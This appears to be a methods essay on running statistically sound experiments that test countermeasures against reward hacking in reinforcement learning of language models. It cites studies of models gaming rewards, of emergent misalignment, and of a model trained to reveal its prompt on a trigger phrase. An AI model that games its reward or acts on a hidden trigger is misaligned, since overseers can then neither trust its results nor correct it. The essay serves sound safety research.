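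Companies that test recommendation algorithms have a similar problem when both algorithms learn from a shared pool of user data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues call the result *symbiosis bias* in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). They studied a test in which the new algorithm promoted recent content in some countries. Engagement with the promoted content was higher in control countries whose content overlapped more with that of the treated countries.

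One remedy is to train each algorithm only on data from its own users. Brennan and colleagues point out that each algorithm then has less data, which may harm one more than the other. For a language model, this would require separate weights for each group of prompts, which means two training runs.

### Effects that stay with one item

Splitting the data within a run works much better when the effect stays with the treated item. If a training set contains an invented sentence, a model may learn to reproduce that sentence without becoming more likely to reproduce another that was left out of the training set. Privacy researchers use this difference to test how much a model reveals about its training data.

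*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on what a model can reveal. In its simplest form, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. Checking the limit directly means training with and without one example hundreds of times. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replaced the repeated runs with many examples in a single run:

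1. Choose many test examples, called *canaries*, and flip a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it.
2. Train one model on the included canaries and the ordinary data.
3. Give each canary a score for how strongly the model seems to have learned it.
4. Guess that the highest-scoring canaries were in the training data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and skip the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses.

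If the privacy guarantee holds, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). For ε = 1.8 that is 86%, and for ε = 4 it is 98%. A success rate well above the limit for some ε shows that the real ε is larger. Steinke and colleagues showed that ε was at least 1.8 for an image classifier with a theoretical guarantee of ε ≤ 4.

Interference affects this test too, but less harmfully. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) gives the example of a program that reports only whether its inputs contain an odd or even number of ones. Someone who knows every input but one can work out the last, so the program offers no privacy. An auditor who has randomised all the inputs can't do this and guesses no better than chance. The audit misses a real leak, but its lower bound on ε remains valid, whereas interference in a test of a countermeasure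 makes the estimate wrong.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) extended the idea to ten experiments in one pre-training run. They retrained OLMo-2-1B on 210 billion tokens and changed 1.8% of the data. Some experiments inserted facts about fictional people and things, while others added benchmark answers or taught the model to reveal its prompt when it saw a trigger phrase.

Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five reproduced the main findings. For example, adding benchmark answers to the training data four times raised the model's scores on those questions by about one percentage point, while adding them 144 times raised scores by 19 points. On 10,000 benchmark questions not used in any experiment, the model scored 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for the original model.

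Bordt and Pawelczyk also compared their model with one from a separate run, the original OLMo-2-1B, to measure how much the added mathematics problems improved its reasoning. The two runs had the same data order apart from the changes.

They call experiments *independent* if the distribution of each experiment's outcome doesn't depend on which of the others are present. To test for this before the main run, they briefly continued training from a partly trained checkpoint, once for each experiment, with that experiment's data making up about 1% of the training data. Each time, they measured the outcomes of all the experiments. Finally, they trained with all of the experiments together.

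To check the method, they did the same with standard benchmarks, which they expected to affect one another. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They found no significant effects between their own ten experiments, although the test was unsuitable for one of them. A short test from one checkpoint could miss interactions that build up slowly.

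A team could use the same method before splitting prompts in reinforcement learning. It would train two branches from one checkpoint, penalising only the treatment prompts in one and no prompts in the other, and compare hacking rates on the control prompts. If these rates differ by more than chance would explain, the within-run comparison is biased.

Most countermeasures would probably fail this test. Bordt and Pawelczyk consider their approach best for outcomes that respond strongly to small changes in the data, and they advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviour. For example, a penalty on half the prompts changes much of the training signal, and the comparison measures the same behaviour in the treatment and control groups.

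### Many prompts, one run

Even without interference, a single run can't show how much the effect varies between runs. Suppose the hacking rate in one run is 20% on 5,000 treatment prompts and 30% on 5,000 control prompts. The difference is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points if we treat the prompts as independent, but that margin applies only to this run. If the true difference varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the margin for the recipe's average effect is about 10 points. Using the 10,000 prompts as the sample size for a claim about the recipe would be pseudoreplication.

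An effect can be statistically significant in every run and still change sign between runs, as in *Why2Speak*. This also happened in *Admissible Diffusion for Multimodal Interventional Trajectories* (2026), which compared separately trained models on 300 test patients. On one measure, the differences between two models' errors were −0.019, 0.012 and 0.014 for three training seeds.

A rare event may also never occur in a single run. Keinan and colleagues describe a program that releases all of its input with a small probability and otherwise releases nothing. If that probability is 1%, about 99 out of 100 one-run audits will detect no leak, however many canaries they include. In the same way, if no hacking emerges during a training run, both groups of prompts have a hacking rate of zero. The estimated difference is then zero with a very narrow interval, even though the run gives the team no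 evidence about whether the countermeasure works.

To measure the variation, a team has to repeat the whole experiment in several runs and use the difference from each run as one data point. These differences may vary less than the hacking rates because the two groups share much of the randomness in each run. If so, a few runs could be enough. But repetition does not remove interference. In the example where the penalty lowered hacking by 50 points but the groups differed by 10, more runs would only make the team more confident in the wrong estimate of 10 points.

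## Testing a reward-hacking countermeasure on a small budget

Suppose a team has a countermeasure against reward hacking and enough compute for about twelve full runs. The team has to compare separate runs or branches. Splitting the prompts of a single run between treatment and control would take the least compute, but a penalty on some prompts also changes hacking on the others. Even with the same recipe, hacking can begin at very different times in different runs.

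### How much onset varies by chance

Deng and colleagues used 325 runs across 33 recipes to study onset, the step at which half of the responses hack. For each of eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model, they trained ten runs, split them at random into two groups of five, and used one group's median onset to predict the other's. Over 100 splits, the average error was 23.5%, and for one recipe it was 44.5%. Onsets varied this much even though all ten runs of a recipe used the same prompt order.

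The 23.5% includes chance variation in both groups, so the error of a five-run estimate relative to a recipe's true median would be about 17%. If onsets are roughly normally distributed, single runs have a standard deviation of about 0.4 times the median. Detecting a countermeasure that delays onset by half would then take about 10 runs per arm, and detecting a delay of a fifth would take about 60.

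Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, as an alternative to more runs. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities that a response will be correct, a hack or something else. At every simulated step, it draws responses from these probabilities and then updates them. The researchers fitted the update rules to ten real runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which took about 133 GPU-hours in total, compared with about 49 for a single run of the larger model. SimHack's average error on the eight recipes was 11.3%, less than half that of five real runs.

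The simulator also requires measuring how the larger model behaves before training. This took about a million sampled responses, the number 20 training runs would generate, so the method makes most sense for screening many recipes. Deng and colleagues used it to choose prompt orders, and in real training the chosen orders reached onset 96.6% later on average than four standard ones. They tested its predictions for changes in model size, prompt order, learning rate and the number of responses per prompt. None of these changes is a countermeasure such as a penalty, so a team would need to check the simulator against real treated runs before relying on it.

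### What the branch point decides

Branching takes less compute than full runs, but the state of the parent determines which question the experiment answers.

| Hacking in the parent | What the branches test | Meaning of a good result |
|---|---|---|
| None so far | Prevention | The countermeasure keeps hacking from starting |
| Rare | Arrest | The countermeasure keeps hacking from spreading |
| Most responses | Reversal | The countermeasure makes a hacking model stop |

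A countermeasure can pass one of these tests and fail another. With a fixed penalty on flagged responses, for example, a flagged response scores below the others in its group while hacks are rare, so GRPO makes it less likely. Once all the responses to a prompt are hacks, they all get the same penalty, which has no effect on that prompt because GRPO only uses differences in reward within the group.

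Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, tested how to prevent and reverse a related problem using supervised fine-tuning. Training a model on bad medical advice mixed with ordinary chat also made it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions 28.5% of the time. To prevent this, Epifano changed a quarter of the bad examples before training. Correcting them lowered the rate to 19.5%, while replacing them with correct answers to other medical questions lowered it only to 23.1%. To reverse it, Epifano trained the misaligned models for 107 more steps on one of the two kinds of data. Both worked about equally well, with rates of 2.4% and 2.5%.

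The prevention gap is less certain than its p-value of 0.010 suggests, because it came from three seeds. Three more seeds gave a larger gap that was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

In the reversal test, 107 steps of ordinary chat data also lowered the hacking rate, to 14.9%. A before-and-after comparison would have shown a 26.1-point reduction from the corrections, but they lowered the rate by 12.5 points more than the chat data did. Hacking can also disappear by itself during reinforcement learning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) describes runs that learned to hack, collapsed to almost no reward, and later learned to hack again. A reversal test therefore needs control branches from the same parent checkpoints.

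It can be hard to tell whether a parent checkpoint is free of hacking. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, there was a lull between the first failed hacks and the successful ones, from about step 10 to step 25, with all five seeds for both models. Branches from step 20 would therefore start from a model that has already tried to hack, even though they might look like a prevention test.

Earlier training can matter in the same way. The models in *Countdown-Code* almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement learning. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, had been trained on example solutions that included about 1.2% hacks, and its hacking rate rose above 80%. When the researchers removed the hacks from the examples before training, the rate stayed near zero throughout. A countermeasure that works on the model trained without hacks may not work on the one trained with them, even though both almost never hack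 at the start.

A rare hack also takes time to spread. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model wrote stories about an ancient forest and secretly earned extra reward for using a particular word. The experiment used a different word each time.

| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
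| Whisper | 83.6% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.8% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.6% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

The "Tuesday" run ended at step 100 with the word in 47.7% of stories and still spreading. Starting frequency is a less reliable guide to onset when runs also differ in other ways. Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher initial hacking rate could reach onset later than one with a lower rate.

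These times affect how long a team's branches should be. If a parent checkpoint produces 256 responses without a hack, its true hacking rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Onset might then be about 20 steps away, or more than 100 if the true rate is much lower. Sampling 2,000 responses without finding a hack would lower the upper limit to 0.15%. Branches from such a parent may have to be nearly as long as full runs. Otherwise, both arms could end with no hacking, which would make the comparison uninformative.

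Branching at a chosen hacking rate is better than branching at a chosen step for testing whether a countermeasure can halt hacking that has already begun. At step 60, one run may have no hacks and another may have almost nothing else, so branching there would test prevention in the first run and reversal in the second.

### Choosing a parent because it later hacked

A useless countermeasure can look effective if a team tests it by picking the finished control runs that hacked, going back to an earlier checkpoint in each, and switching on the countermeasure. Selecting runs this way does avoid using compute on parent runs that would never have hacked.

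Suppose every parent has a 50% chance of hacking after the branch point, with or without the countermeasure. If the team selects only parents whose original runs hacked, the hacking rate in those runs is 100% by construction. About half of the treated branches will hack, so the countermeasure will seem to have halved the hacking rate. Comparing the treated branches with new control branches that use new seeds removes this bias, because about half of the controls will hack too.

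Even with new controls, the result applies only to parent runs like those selected. Suppose 60% of parent runs hack, and the countermeasure lowers the chance of hacking by 60 percentage points in branches from their checkpoints and by 10 points in branches from the others. Selecting only the parents that hacked gives an estimate of 60 points, but the average over all parents is 40.

A selection rule based only on what the team can see at the branch point is more useful. For example, it could select every run at the first checkpoint where at least 5% of responses show reward hacking. The result then applies to runs that reach this state, which a team can recognize in a future run without knowing how that run will end.

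### When each run either hacks or does not

A simple outcome to measure is whether a run ended up hacking, as in the ten-seed comparisons by Wong and colleagues. They counted a run as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct responses or if the model's rate of correct answers fell below half its starting value. Without the second rule, a countermeasure that ruined the model could count as a success.

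Suppose 8 of 10 control runs hack and 2 of 10 treated runs do. *Fisher's exact test* treats the arms as independent groups. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 runs into two groups of ten, and 4,252 of them split the ten hacking runs at least as unevenly as 8 to 2. The two-sided p-value is therefore 4,252/184,756, or about 0.023.

If the runs are paired by seed, the usual choice is *McNemar's test*, which uses only the pairs where one run hacked and the other did not. If the treatment does nothing, the hacking run is equally likely to come from either arm, so the exact test treats each such pair as a fair coin flip. The same totals can come from three different sets of pairs.

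| Pairs where only the control hacked | Pairs where only the treated run hacked | McNemar's p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.070 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.109 |

Even in the best case, McNemar's exact test gives a higher p-value than Fisher's test. With ten runs per arm, whenever McNemar's test is significant at the 5% level, Fisher's test on the same totals is too. With more runs, McNemar's test can be better, provided the paired outcomes agree closely.

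If the countermeasure works well, control and treated runs that share a seed cannot agree closely on whether they hack. When 80% of control runs and 20% of treated runs hack, at least 60% of the pairs must disagree, and the highest possible correlation is 0.25. For a small experiment with a yes-or-no outcome, separate seeds and Fisher's exact test are the better choice.

Ten runs per arm is still a small experiment. If the true shares of runs that hack are 80% and 20%, Fisher's test will reach significance only about 64% of the time. With three runs per arm it can never reach significance, because even the most extreme result, three hacking runs against none, gives a p-value of 0.10.

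### When a run ends before hacking begins

Onset times give more information than whether each run hacked, since they distinguish a run that starts hacking at step 60 from one that starts at step 170. Some runs end before onset, so their onset times are *censored*, meaning that the team knows only that hacking would have started after the last step, if at all.

Suppose five control runs reach onset at steps 60, 75, 90, 120 and 150, for an average of 99. Two treated runs reach it at steps 110 and 170, and the other three have not reached it when training stops at step 200. Dropping those three gives a treated average of 140 and a delay of 41 steps, but it excludes the runs in which the countermeasure worked best. Setting them to 200 gives an average of 176 and a delay of 77 steps, which is the smallest average delay consistent with the data.

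For runs that never reached onset, Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset. This keeps those runs in the analysis but can make the results look more precise than they are. For the recipe with the lowest learning rate, the simulator and the five real runs both predicted the median onset with zero error, probably because most of that recipe's runs never reached onset and so got the same value. Without this recipe, the average error of predictions from five real runs rises from 23.5% to 26.9%.

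A rank test does not need an onset time for the censored runs. If all runs have the same length, the test ranks them by onset and ties those without one for last. In the example, an exact rank test gives a p-value of 0.032. Fisher's test, which uses only the number of runs that hacked in each arm (five control and two treated), gives 0.17. For runs of different lengths, a log-rank test is more suitable. At each onset, it compares the arms using only the runs that are still training and have not yet hacked.

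These methods assume that the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to how close the run is to hacking. If the team stops runs early because their reward looks suspicious, it records them as free of hacking just before they would have hacked. The team should therefore choose one stopping step for both arms in advance.

Extending some runs helps check whether the countermeasure prevents hacking or only delays it. Wong and colleagues did this on an easier set of problems, where some runs had not hacked by step 400. They continued the runs to step 800 and found only minor differences.

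Some of the runs that Golechha and colleagues describe stopped hacking and started again, so first onset alone misses part of the outcome. The team should also report the final hacking rate, and the solve rate to show whether the countermeasure merely slowed all learning.

### Hacking on new tasks

A team may also want to know whether the countermeasure reduces hacking on tasks outside training. In *Countdown-Code*, larger penalties during training on number puzzles reduced the hacking rate on a separate programming test from 38% to 15%. This rate is the share of hacks among solutions that passed the visible tests, so a countermeasure that changes how many solutions pass can change the rate even if the number of hacks stays the same.

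The run is the unit of analysis, no matter how many new tasks the test contains. Golechha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with two seeds in each of two setups, then ran several tests for misaligned behaviour on the finished models. On one test, the rates for the two seeds were 65% and 39% in the first setup, and 44% and 71% in the second. Based on these four runs, the standard deviation between runs of the same setup is roughly 19 points. With that much variation, detecting a 20-point reduction would take about 14 runs per arm.

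The team must also decide which checkpoint to test. Golechha and colleagues usually picked one by hand, just after hacking had peaked. That works for studying models that hack, but a run with the countermeasure may never have such a peak. Testing every run at the same final step avoids this problem.

### Separating design seeds from test seeds

A team developing a countermeasure makes many choices, such as the size of the penalty and the threshold for flagging a response. If it bases these choices on certain runs, it will partly fit the countermeasure to random variation in those runs.

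This problem is older than language models. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) describes tuning a program that solves logic problems, using one problem and one random seed. The tuned settings did very well on that seed but lost their advantage on new seeds, even on the same problem. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023), the best settings that one tuning method found for a simple control task performed more than four times worse on new seeds. The paper recommends tuning on several seeds and evaluating on others.

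Wong and colleagues built a hack detector from the training runs of three seeds. It suppressed hacking on both old and new seeds. Its readings showed no drift when the researchers repeated training on the original three seeds, but clear drift on seven new ones. A team therefore needs to test a countermeasure on seeds that were not used to build it.

If the team adjusts the penalty after seeing the test results, it needs new seeds to repeat the test. The team should also write down the main outcome, the statistical test and the standard for success before it trains the test runs. Epifano did this in an experiment on a model that had learned to hack from examples. Replacing a quarter of the hacking examples with honest ones lowered a 100-point hacking score by 21.0 points more than deleting them did (p = 0.020). The plan required a difference of more than 21.3 points, so Epifano reported the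 result as unresolved.

### A plan for about twelve runs

In this example, a full run has 200 steps, so twelve runs take 2,400 steps. That would be about 600 GPU-hours for a model like Deng and colleagues' larger one. Earlier experience suggests that hacking usually takes over before step 100.

| Stage | Training | Steps | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A/A pairs | Four control runs of 100 steps, each with its own seed | 400 | The recipe leads to hacking, at roughly this point |
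| 2. Branches | One treated and one control branch of 50 steps from each of four parents | 400 | The countermeasure slows the spread of hacking once it has begun |
| 3. Fresh full runs | Four treated and four control runs of 200 steps, all with new seeds | 1,600 | Using the countermeasure from the start delays or prevents hacking |

**Stage 1.** The four runs form two A/A pairs. They give only a very rough estimate of how much the onset of hacking varies, since the true standard deviation could be from 0.6 to 3.7 times the measured one. Even if all four runs hack, the true share of hacking runs could still be as low as 47%. If two or more show no hacking by step 100, the team should lengthen the runs or choose another environment before going on, because there would be little hacking for a countermeasure to reduce. The team should also save a checkpoint every few steps and repeat the start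 of one run to check that the software is deterministic.

**Stage 2.** The parent from each run is the first checkpoint at which at least 5% of responses contain a hack. In Prime Intellect's experiment, a behaviour that started at 7.8% took over in 11 steps, so 50-step branches should be long enough to show whether hacking spreads. Because the parents already exist, the allocation formula favours one branch per arm from each parent.

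The analysis uses one difference per parent. If the four differences in final hacking rate have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error is about 32 points, small enough to detect a fall from 90% to 30% but not one from 90% to 70%. This stage is mainly for finding faults and choosing settings. A weak result is a reason to reconsider the countermeasure, but it does not rule out that the countermeasure could prevent hacking if applied earlier, because hacking had already begun in every parent.

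In stage 3, the team stops changing the countermeasure and trains the eight new runs. Every run gets its own seed, because with four pairs the break-even correlation, above which pairing helps, is 0.41, and no published measurement justifies assuming one that high for hacking. The main test is an unpaired rank test on when hacking starts. Its p-value is 0.029 if every treated run starts hacking later than every control run or never starts, and any overlap between the arms puts it above 0.05.

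Only a large effect is likely to pass this test. Even if the countermeasure doubles the typical onset time, the arms will separate completely only about 40% of the time, assuming runs vary as much as Deng and colleagues' data suggest. Adding the control runs from stage 1 would be a mistake, because the team went ahead only after seeing them hack. If none of the four treated runs hacks, the true share of treated runs that would hack could still be as high as 53%, so the team can say that the countermeasure reduces hacking but not that it eliminates it.

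A team that has already settled on its countermeasure could skip stage 2 and use those 400 steps for two more full runs. With five runs per arm, the rank test can reach significance even if the arms overlap slightly. But the team would lose the chance to find a fault in the countermeasure before using most of its budget.
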